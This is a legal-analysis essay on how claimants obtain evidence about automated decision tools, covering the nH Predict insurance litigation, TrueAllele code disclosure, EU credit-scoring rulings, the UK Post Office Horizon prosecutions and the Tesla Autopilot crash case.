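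In March 2026, in a further decision in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce material on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they had designed it to replace doctors. The company also had to produce records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool, performance reviews of care coordinators, and the savings it had expected from buying naviHealth. Some of this material goes back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth started using the tool, so that the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after. UnitedHealth objected that one request rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Elkins answered that the parties could argue about that later, so the company could not withhold evidence of the tool's influence by denying that it had any.

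In the same order, Elkins refused the plaintiffs the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind nH Predict. The loss is tolerable for this claim, because emails and staff targets are probably better evidence than code of whether employees followed the tool. A plaintiff trying to prove that the tool malfunctioned would need the code and data much more. Elkins also refused the plaintiffs' request for records from two other kinds of hospital. UnitedHealth had filed a declaration that naviHealth did not use nH Predict there, and the plaintiffs had nothing to contradict it. The declaration may well be true, but UnitedHealth held most of the evidence that could have contradicted it.

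InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company then got an extra month because it was struggling to collect nearly nine years of records. By the summer the parties were arguing about damages. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) proposes measuring them partly by how much customers overpaid for plans that lacked the promised reviews. This could spare the plaintiffs from working out how many days of care each patient lost. UnitedHealth wanted to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly stops courts from awarding damages that would alter a price filed with a regulator. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed it to amend its defence.

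The Georgetown Litigation Tracker lists 49 major filings up to 18 September 2026, and none is a ruling on whether the plaintiffs can sue as a class. Almost three years after the first complaint, the court had not decided whether nH Predict or the doctors made the decisions.

### Where the 90% error rate comes from

The 90% error rate that accounts of this case often give for nH Predict is an allegation, not the result of a test of the tool. The plaintiffs allege, "upon information and belief", that the insurer or federal administrative judges reverse more than 90% of the denials that patients appeal. They count these reversals as the tool's errors.

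The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of every 100,000 denials, 200 patients would appeal and 180 would win, and nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800. Even if every appeal had the right result, the share of wrongful denials could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than average, or at least more help with the paperwork. The 0.2% figure is also uncertain, because the plaintiffs took it from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance.

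A reversed denial also doesn't necessarily mean the prediction was wrong. The patient may have sent in new medical records, or a reviewer may have treated an accurate average as a strict limit. If UnitedHealth is right that its doctors ignore nH Predict, the reversal rate measures how often the doctors' own decisions are overturned.

A Senate investigation that Elkins cited provides better evidence of influence. UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using a new contractor, naviHealth, and a new tool, nH Predict, in the same month of 2019. The increase could therefore be due to naviHealth's staff and procedures, and the plaintiffs need the internal documents to separate their effect from the tool's.

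### How discretion can break up a class action

Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners, sued the insurer State Farm, alleging that it subjected Black customers' claims to greater scrutiny. They cited a 2021 survey in which Black policyholders were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork. Under American housing law, they have to prove only that one of State Farm's policies had unequal effects, not that the company intended to discriminate. To sue on behalf of other customers, however, they have to identify a question that all the claims share. The US Supreme Court held in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011) that leaving decisions to individual discretion is not enough to give a class such a question.

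State Farm admitted using almost two dozen automated or rule-based tools to route claims and identify possible fraud. But according to Cen and colleagues, it argued that employees ultimately handled each claim at their own discretion. If a court accepts this argument, each homeowner has to sue separately.

If the court did not accept the homeowners as a class, they would lose evidence as well as the advantage of suing together. A single file might show a request for more receipts, which could have been made for many reasons. With ten thousand files, a statistician could check whether employees ask for more receipts when the software has flagged a claim, and whether the software flags Black customers more often. State Farm might then show that the flagged claims really were unusual. Neither side could establish much from one file. UnitedHealth's customers are in a better position because they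 can all point to the same written promise, but they also need the court to accept them as a class.

### Needing evidence to get evidence

Cen and colleagues catalogued ten recurring arguments about access to evidence in lawsuits over AI and other automated tools, and their work shows how these arguments reinforce each other. A company first objects that the claimant has not shown why she needs access to the system. If she gives reasons, the company replies that trade secrets, privacy or cost justify withholding the material anyway. To overcome that objection, she has to explain more specifically what is wrong with the system, which she usually cannot do without access. Cen and colleagues call this private control over the evidence the "privatization of proof". They analysed selected cases, so their work does not show how often courts refuse access in general.

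Cen and colleagues counted in full the cases in which parties fought over the source code of TrueAllele, a commercial program that analyses DNA evidence and calculates how strongly it points to a particular person. Criminal defendants have asked for the code so that their own experts can look for errors. The study found 24 such proceedings, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them.

In one of these, *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeal court reasoned that the defence's expert already understood TrueAllele's method, which the developer had described in patents and articles. Her knowledge therefore counted against the request for the code, but an expert who understood less would presumably have had trouble explaining why she needed it.

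A New Jersey appeal court took the opposite view in *State v. Pickett* (2021). It looked at who had written the seven peer-reviewed validation studies that were supposed to make an independent check unnecessary. Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele and had a financial interest in it, had written six, and the seventh acknowledged his involvement. The court saw that it would be circular to refuse an independent test because the developer's own tests had gone well.

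The defence in *Pickett* could also point to FST, another DNA program that used the same general method. A federal court had ordered disclosure of its code in 2016, and reviewers then found that FST left out some DNA locations that carried little information. Nobody could have discovered this step from the documentation, and it turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. TrueAllele may not contain the same mistake, but the FST example shows that a published description of a method can be accurate and still omit the part that goes wrong. The defence could make this argument only because another court had already ordered disclosure of FST's code.

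Companies have other advantages over the people who challenge them. Cen and colleagues list seven: access to models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. Courts and scholars have paid most attention to the first four, but a claimant who receives a copy of a model is not much better off without someone to run it.

The list is useful mainly because one kind of access can sometimes replace another. A claimant who cannot look inside a model may learn as much by running enough queries through it and studying the logs. For example, the housing agency could keep its code secret but let an expert submit 5,000 invented applications that differ only in whether the income comes from part-time work. That would be a good test of whether the tool misreads payslips, but the applicant would still need records of what officials saw and then did to show whether the official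 followed the score.

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test that judges could apply to such disputes before trial, building on the existing requirements of relevance, proportionality and necessity. The judge uses the legal claim as the baseline for how much access the claimant should get, and considers whether a reasonable alternative would serve as well as the material she asked for. Elkins's order follows a similar logic. The patients' claim is about who made the decisions, so they got the documents on how staff used nH Predict but not its code. In a TrueAllele case, the program's calculation is itself evidence against the defendant, which is a much stronger reason to let an independent expert examine the program.

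### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Companies have legitimate reasons to object to disclosure. Source code can be valuable to a competitor, and a fraudster could use an insurer's fraud-detection rules to avoid being caught. Meta said it withheld the mix of data behind its Llama 2 language model for competitive reasons. Judges can often address these concerns by restricting the material to lawyers and named experts. The objection is much weaker when customers ask for their own results. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege that employees refused to give patients their nH Predict reports because the information was proprietary, but a competitor would gain little from one patient's predicted discharge date.

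Privacy is a harder objection to answer because the people it protects are not parties to the case. To show that a tool treats some applicants worse than others, a claimant needs other applicants' files. When newspapers suing OpenAI asked for its users' chats, its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected on privacy grounds and called for something like an "AI privilege". Cen and colleagues observe that OpenAI has used such chats to train its own models. This weakens the company's position, but users may still reasonably object to a newspaper's lawyers reading their conversations. Removing names helps, at least when the rest of the text does not identify the person.

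Producing evidence can also be a real burden. UnitedHealth searched the files of 16 employees and found more than 50,000 documents, which it reduced to 37,749 by removing duplicates and combining email threads. By February 2026 it had handed over nearly 55,000 pages. In the newspapers' case, OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which the newspapers could search its training data. They had spent over 150 hours searching when the results on one machine were deleted. The New York Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the machine. The newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny individual facts, in what the company counted as nearly 500 million requests.

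But disclosure costs less if a deployer has kept good records. An agency that stores each score, the time an official opened it and the final decision can produce them in an afternoon. If courts excuse a deployer because its records are scattered, or treat deleted records as irrelevant, they reward poor record-keeping. Judges could ask why a search would be so expensive before accepting the expense as a reason not to disclose.

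### When the score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. The word "solely" seems to let a bank avoid the rule by having a clerk sign each refusal and then arguing that a person decided.

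The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21, 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA about the data and calculation behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

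The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain anything, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. Treating the score as the decision placed the duty to explain it on SCHUFA, which had the information.

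*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) concerned what that company must then disclose. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. The housing applicant might learn, for example, that she would have passed if her monthly income had varied by less than a fifth, and she could check that against her payslips.

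If the company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. The customer therefore does not have to prove what is in the material before a neutral body looks at it, which removes much of the circularity that Cen and colleagues describe. The information may still be unreliable, because the company writes the explanation and a judge may not be able to check it against a model with hundreds of variables.

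The claimant still has to prove that the score influenced the decision. The Court of Justice did not set a percentage for "draws strongly", so national courts have to assess it on the facts. The SCHUFA case was easy because low scores almost always led to refusal. A lender that rejects 60% of people with low scores would be a harder case, and the lender has the figures. But evidence of what a lender usually does may be enough, and it is easier to obtain than proof of what one clerk was thinking. Mehrara could not rely on that kind of evidence. Chinook would probably fall outside the rule as the court described it, because it arranged her information without scoring her. A tool like nH Predict would be a closer case, and much would depend on whether the doctors really ignore it.

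A claimant who proves that AI strongly influenced a decision has not proved that the AI malfunctioned. An automated decision can also be lawful under one of the exceptions, in which case she can generally ask for a human to review it. To get compensation, she has to prove a breach of the regulation, damage, and a causal link between them. The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would not have helped in cases where AI merely advised a human decision-maker.

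Lenders can adapt to the SCHUFA ruling too. A bank might tell its clerks to overrule the credit score from time to time, and then argue that it no longer draws strongly on the score. To rebut that argument, an applicant would need to know how often the clerks overrule the score and for whom, and the bank has those records.

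## The English presumption that computers work properly, and the Post Office prosecutions

Canada's immigration department and UnitedHealth both played down what their software had done, but the British Post Office openly relied on its software to prosecute hundreds of the people who ran its branches. It told courts that its accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing, so nobody disputed that Horizon had influenced the decision to prosecute. The dispute was over whether Horizon had malfunctioned, and English courts presumed that computers worked properly. Horizon was conventional accounting software, but the presumption has no exception for AI.

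For about fifteen years before the Horizon trials, anyone who relied on a computer document in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working.

### Section 69 and its certificates

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer document inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any faults were of a kind that did not affect the document. That party also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. This wording, reprinted in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), put both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion on the party relying on the document.

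Prosecutors could usually meet these burdens with little evidence. The Act let them rely on a certificate signed by somebody responsible for the computer. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, a store detective testified that the till records showed no sale of the goods and that there had been no trouble with the tills. She understood how the shop used the tills but was not a computer expert. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted her evidence and thought that courts would rarely need an expert.

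Defendants used the section to raise technical points. In *DPP v McKeown* (1997), the clock on a breath-testing machine was wrong by more than an hour, and the defence argued that the machine was therefore not operating properly. It took an appeal to the House of Lords, then the highest court, to establish the sensible answer that the clock did not matter because it had no effect on the measurement of alcohol.

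Both sides could reasonably call section 69 a formality, because prosecutors had to collect certificates for computers that nobody doubted, and a defendant who did have doubts got a signed certificate instead of a list of known faults. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a post on Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London, adds that the section required a yes-or-no answer about whether a computer was working. Such an answer is rarely possible for software, because all large programs contain bugs and some bugs look like normal behaviour.

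In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It believed that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering wrong data, and section 69 did little about either. Networks were making it harder for any one person to vouch for a system. A party might also need a printout from somebody else's computer, such as a bank's, and have no way of showing that the computer had worked properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and from 2000 the courts returned to an older common-law presumption that mechanical instruments, such as traffic lights, are working properly unless there is evidence otherwise.

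In a passage that Bentham's Gaze quotes, the Commission recognised that a defendant who knew nothing about a machine might struggle to produce evidence against it. It said that very little evidence might be enough, and that courts would not convict people merely because they had failed to produce evidence they were in no position to have. On this view, the defendant had only a light burden of production, and once she met it, the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was reliable.

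### What Horizon reported

Horizon recorded the transactions at each branch and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. The sub-postmaster, who ran the branch as a self-employed agent, counted what was there. Suppose Horizon's figure was £31,400 and she counted £27,400, a shortfall of £4,000. She might have stolen the money, but an assistant might have given wrong change, or the software might have recorded a transaction twice. The Post Office usually demanded that she pay the difference. If she could not, and declared £31,400 so that the branch could open the next morning, she had committed false accounting.

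To rebut the presumption, she needed evidence that Horizon might have gone wrong at her branch. She could print out some of her own transactions, but Fujitsu, which built and ran Horizon, held the full transaction data and the engineers' records of errors. An article in Computer Weekly points out that a defendant can rebut the presumption only with evidence that she is unlikely to have without access to the system.

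Seema Misra got further than most defendants in challenging the Horizon evidence. The Post Office accused her of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in West Byfleet, Surrey. Her lawyers hired a computer expert and repeatedly asked for more of Fujitsu's records. They argued that the case should be stopped because material was missing, but judges refused. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence in support of Horizon. The jury convicted her in October 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant.

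Around the time of Misra's trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a bug that had affected about 60 branches. The bug removed a discrepancy from the branch's screen but left it in the central records, so a sub-postmaster could believe her accounts balanced when the Post Office's figures showed that they did not. In the meeting notes, which Misra's lawyers never saw, staff mentioned the possible effect on pending court cases and warned that the bug could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies".

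The Post Office also sued sub-postmasters in the civil courts. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, disputed a shortfall of about £25,000. The High Court held in 2007 that he had to prove his accounts wrong because he had signed them. A signature, like the presumption about computers, could therefore leave a sub-postmaster to show that the figures were wrong. Castleton had no lawyer and could not do so, and the judge ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000.

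### What the error logs contained

In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters, sued together, backed by a litigation funder. They asked for Fujitsu's Known Error Log, in which engineers described faults and how to deal with them. The Post Office first questioned whether the log existed, and then whether it was relevant. The claimants eventually got it, along with a very large number of incident reports, which let their expert look for bugs that no individual defendant had known to ask about.

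Mr Justice Fraser ruled in December 2019 that the first version of Horizon, which ran until 2010, was "not remotely robust", and that its replacement was somewhat better but still had many bugs. Bugs in both could create false shortfalls. In 2015, for example, a sub-postmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, was transferring £8,000 in cash when the screen seemed to freeze. She kept pressing Enter, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, leaving her £24,000 short.

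Fraser also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied this for years. He described its insistence that Horizon was reliable as "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat".

The judgment established, according to Bentham's Gaze, that software errors could possibly have caused the shortfalls, but it did not identify which ones they had caused. Such a possibility may carry little weight in a civil claim, but in a criminal trial the prosecution has to exclude reasonable doubt. The Court of Appeal therefore asked in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021) whether each prosecution had depended on Horizon or whether independent evidence showed that money was missing. It quashed 39 convictions and upheld three in which Horizon's reliability had not been essential.

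The logs were good evidence because engineers had written them to fix faults, not to win lawsuits. But obtaining them was too expensive for anyone defending herself over a £4,000 shortfall. The Post Office settled the case for £57.75 million, and the claimants' legal and funding costs took most of it. In a speech reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, put the Post Office's own spending at over £100 million.

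Published counts of the cases differ. Dillon's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* gives over 900 wrongful convictions, while Biles's *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence* (2025) gives more than 700 prosecutions. The lower figure roughly matches the cases the Post Office brought itself, and the higher one includes cases brought by other prosecutors. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024, but not those the Department for Work and Pensions had obtained. That department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters over benefits, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026), and in July 2026 campaigners were still complaining about how slowly it was reviewing the cases.

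### How much the presumption was to blame

Bentham's Gaze calls the presumption "the cause of widespread injustice". Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and human rights lawyer, told the House of Lords that it had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases (Parallel Parliament). If they are right, section 69 would probably have protected the sub-postmasters had Parliament kept it.

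There is reason to doubt that section 69 would have prevented the Horizon convictions, because it may have failed to prevent earlier wrongful ones. In the 1990s, while section 69 was in force, the Post Office prosecuted people over shortfalls shown by Capture, a program some branches used for their accounts before Horizon. Lord Beamish says the program was faulty and relied on floppy disks that could become corrupted. He estimates there are fewer than 30 such cases. The government has agreed to pay compensation, but in March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the first appeal.

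The Horizon cases suggest why, because Fujitsu kept using wording close to section 69 in its witness statements long after the repeal. Its staff stated that, to the best of their knowledge, the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the information. Fraser found this standard text in statements from 2010, the year of Misra's trial, and again in a 2019 statement for his own court. The Post Office could easily have obtained section 69 certificates from Fujitsu, the company that kept the error log.

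The Post Office's conduct as a prosecutor did more direct damage. The Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 required it to give the defence any material that might reasonably undermine its case. The notes about the vanishing discrepancies plainly met that test. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that Jenkins had failed to disclose bugs he knew about, and that this had put the Post Office in breach of its duties. If Misra had received the notes before her trial, she could have met her burden of production, and the prosecution would have had to prove that Horizon was reliable. The presumption would still have existed, but it would probably have made little difference.

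Prosecutors also brought charges that their own files did not support. Jo Hamilton ran a branch in Hampshire with a shortfall of about £36,000. The Post Office charged her with theft even though its investigator had reported that he could find no evidence of it. It dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay the money, on the understanding that she would not blame Horizon. Many others pleaded guilty too. No judge applied the presumption at trial in these cases, though lawyers must have considered it when they advised their clients on their chances of winning.

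The presumption still made all this easier. A prosecutor who expects to have to prove that a system works has to ask the supplier about its faults, and may then have to disclose the answers. The presumption let the Post Office avoid asking. It also makes disclosure requests look unreasonable, because a log of faults at other branches will seem irrelevant to a judge who assumes that Horizon worked in West Byfleet. The Court of Appeal in *Hamilton* described more than reliance on this rule of evidence. It found that the Post Office had treated a shortfall on an unreliable system as a definite loss and proceeded as if "it were for the accused to prove that no such loss had occurred".

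The Law Commission had relied on judges to accept very little evidence as enough to rebut the presumption. Perhaps an unexplained shortfall and an honest-looking defendant should have been enough, but the Commission's reassurance was not in the statute, and trial courts did not accept so little. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, argues in a speech reprinted by Parallel Parliament that any defence lawyer can now point to Horizon to show that the presumption is wrong. This may make judges more sceptical, but Horizon shows only that some computer evidence is badly wrong, and a prosecutor can fairly reply that the present case involves a different system.

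### What might replace it

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose, how easily defendants could rebut it, and what should replace it. Any reform would apply to evidence generated by software, including AI, Horizon and fraud-detection software. It would not apply to evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and reports of data extracted from phones.

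The line is hard to draw. A breathalyser calculates its reading from a sensor, so it too generates evidence in the ordinary sense. The ministry does not explain why it leaves breathalysers out, but it mentions elsewhere that computer evidence is common in driving cases, which courts handle in very large numbers.

In February 2026, Chakrabarti and others proposed an amendment to bring back section 69. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by the law reform charity JUSTICE, supported the amendment and mentioned the coming use of AI and deepfakes in criminal cases. Section 69 would force prosecutors to say something about every system they rely on, but judging by *Shephard* and Fujitsu's standard paragraph, it need not be informative.

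In March, Chakrabarti moved a different amendment, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. It would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Most prosecutions could then carry on as before. The amendment's effect would depend largely on what counts as a reasonable challenge. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked in the same debate how anyone could make a case against a faulty system without proper access to it.

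Bentham's Gaze recommends a staged procedure, devised by the barrister Paul Marshall and others, that deals with access more directly. If a party challenges important computer evidence on reasonable grounds, the other side has to search for a fixed set of documents. These include records of known bugs, the standards the developers followed, audit reports, and evidence that error reports and software changes were managed properly. The side doing the search also has to show that someone with suitable knowledge and authority carried it out. A more detailed examination follows only if the documents reveal bad management, a worrying number of bugs or a specific relevant error, or if the records are inadequate.

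This procedure would have suited the Horizon cases because it requires the type of record that decided *Bates*. A defendant would not need to know the name of the log. Missing records would also count against the party that should have kept them, which would give companies a reason to keep them. But the procedure still depends on an honest search, and the Post Office questioned whether the log existed even when it faced 555 claimants and a High Court judge. The old problem could also return if judges read "reasonable grounds" to require technical evidence before they ordered the first stage. A sub-postmaster's consistent denial, with no trace of the missing money in her bank account, ought to be enough.

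AI creates a problem that neither section 69 nor the staged procedure was designed for. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, argues that section 69 and the presumption are both outdated for systems whose outputs are probabilities. Suppose the police compare a suspect's face with 200,000 photographs, using a tool that wrongly matches one pair in 100,000. They should expect two false matches even when the tool is working properly, so asking whether it was working properly will not help an innocent man it picks out. He needs to know how often the tool is wrong on pictures like the one in his case, which a record of bugs may not show. For such systems, the first stage of disclosure should probably include test results as well as error logs.

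### The objection about cost

EMM Legal's *'Hard Cases Make Bad Laws'* says the 2025 consultation could conceivably lead to one of the biggest changes to prosecutors' obligations in a generation. Almost every criminal case now includes evidence from a computer. If the prosecution had to prove that each phone, camera and database worked, trials would take longer, and guilty defendants could demand proof just to cause delay.

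Bentham's Gaze replies that the disclosure it proposes covers documents that any professionally managed system already has. That is a fair answer for the Post Office or a bank, but less convincing for a corner shop's till, or for records that the police obtain from a foreign phone company with no interest in the trial. The Law Commission raised this last problem in 1997, and it has become more common since. A workable rule would have to treat a prosecutor that relies on its own system, as the Post Office did, more strictly than one that relies on someone else's.

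In the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot described a letter from the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, about how other countries treat digital evidence. According to the letter, France requires proof that the evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He pointed out that these countries' criminal courts still function. That offers some reassurance that a stricter rule is workable, but section 69 also looked strict, and the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence as enough to satisfy it. The comparison would be more useful if it showed how much proof the foreign courts accept as enough in an ordinary case.

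### What the government has decided since

The Victims and Courts Act 2026 left the presumption in place. Chakrabarti withdrew both of her amendments, the second after Levitt offered to keep working on the issue. After meeting Levitt, Lord Arbuthnot had the impression that she wanted to deal with it through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases and can be changed without an Act of Parliament. He asked for the civil rules to be changed too. Lord Beamish suspected that the government had put aside its own consultation as "too hard to deal with".

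The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* record that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. Chakrabarti's second amendment would have required such proof only after a reasonable challenge. The committee approved draft rules, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates.

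The draft is much narrower than either amendment. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* describes it as a way to encourage compliance with conditions already in statute. One of these, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, applies when a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, and requires the party relying on the statement to prove that the information was accurate. The section expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated. The section would help a sub-postmaster if a clerk had typed £8,000 as £80,000, but not if the clerk had typed the right amount and Horizon had recorded it four times.

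Even this had not become law by the summer. The committee signed *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* on 12 June, and most of them took effect on 5 October. They do not amend the rules on hearsay evidence, where this change would go.

The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), published in July, sets out the government's plans for criminal disclosure. The "rebuttable presumption" it discusses concerns categories of material that prosecutors should expect to disclose, not whether computers work. The government also agreed to make clear that investigators may use technology to search large collections for relevant material without reading every item. That could help defendants get documents sooner, but a faulty search tool could miss the error log a defendant needs, possibly without either side noticing.

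The Post Office used its own investigators, but the official code on how investigators record, keep and reveal evidence formally applies to police officers. An independent review recommended that the government consider extending the code's obligations to anyone who carries out a criminal investigation. Thirteen years after Clarke's advice, the government accepted the intent of the recommendation and said it would keep the issue under consideration.

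## American product liability and the Tesla Autopilot crash case

English courts gave the benefit of the doubt to the Post Office, which knew far more about its software than the people it prosecuted. American product liability law sometimes favours the injured person instead, by letting a jury infer that a manufacturer was at fault or by making the manufacturer justify its design. Judges developed these rules for products such as bottles and building machinery. Courts now have to decide product liability claims about cars that partly drive themselves, such as the Tesla that killed Naibel Benavides Leon in Florida in 2019.

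### A broken bottle and a tipping loader

Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one broke in her hand and cut it badly. She could not say what the bottling company had done wrong, and somebody at the restaurant had thrown away the pieces. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), the Supreme Court of California still upheld a jury's verdict in her favour. It relied on res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine under which a jury may infer negligence from an accident that does not normally happen without it, if the defendant controlled the thing that caused the harm. The company no longer had the bottle when it broke, but had filled and inspected it, and the evidence suggested that nobody had damaged it since.

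The doctrine got Escola's case to the jury without evidence of a specific mistake at the bottling plant. In most states it only allows the jury to infer negligence, and the claimant keeps the burden of persuasion. It is much less useful when a person shares control with a machine. Cars often crash without being defective, so a crash alone is weak evidence against the manufacturer.

The same court went further in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). Ray Barker was lifting timber with a high-lift loader on a building site when the loader began to tip. He jumped off, and some of the timber fell on him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilisers and a seat belt, among other things. The court held that a claimant can prove a design defective by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can prove that the design caused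 the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The second route moves the burden of persuasion to the manufacturer. The court reasoned that most of the evidence is technical and "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". The parents in *Schaffer* made almost the same argument 27 years later and lost.

But the claimant has to prove causation first, and the parties often dispute causation when AI is involved. A modern loader, for example, might have software that limits how far its arm can reach. After an accident, the operator says the software let the arm reach too far, and the manufacturer says the operator overrode it. The manufacturer does not have to justify the design until the operator proves that the software contributed to the accident, even if the manufacturer holds the only log.

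Alaska adopted the *Barker* rule, but most states did not. Many require the claimant to prove that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out more basic obstacles. Few courts have decided whether software is a product at all, and the usual answer is no, unless the software is part of a physical object. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The family of Benavides Leon faced neither obstacle, because a Tesla is plainly a product and the driver mentioned "cruise control" to the police at the scene.

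### What Autopilot and the driver did

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within the lane and adjusts the car's speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. It limited the car to 45 mph on roads like this one, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and severely injuring him. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family settled with McGee and also sued Tesla.

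Both sides agreed that Autopilot had been on to some degree. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor sounded a warning about them. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact. The parties disagreed about which functions McGee had suspended by pressing the accelerator, particularly whether automatic emergency braking was still available.

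The parties disagreed much more about Autopilot's influence on McGee. The plaintiffs argued that it had made him complacent. He testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, though he also said he knew it was his job to watch the road. In the three months he had owned the car, the system had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, putting the car into park and back into drive, and carrying on with Autopilot. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, had concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive.

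Tesla replied that people dropped phones and ran stop signs long before Autopilot existed, and that other drivers had crashed at this junction without it. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, admitted she could only speculate about whether McGee would have been using his phone in an ordinary car.

On the question of malfunction, the plaintiffs mostly criticized the design. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads where its own manual told them not to, while Cadillac already restricted its equivalent to suitable roads. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla monitored drivers' attention too weakly and that the car should have braked or warned McGee. Tesla answered that its emergency braking was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash. Cummings could not say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or they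 had failed on their own, because the systems depend on each other in ways that are hard for an outsider to see.

Florida law placed the full burden of proof on the plaintiffs, who had to prove a defect and show that it was more likely than not a substantial factor in causing the harm. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of their four claims but let a jury hear the ones about defective design and inadequate warnings. Her ruling did not shift the burden, because a judge at that stage has to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour. She also confirmed that an injury can have several causes and that Autopilot did not need to be the main one.

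### The data that Tesla could not find

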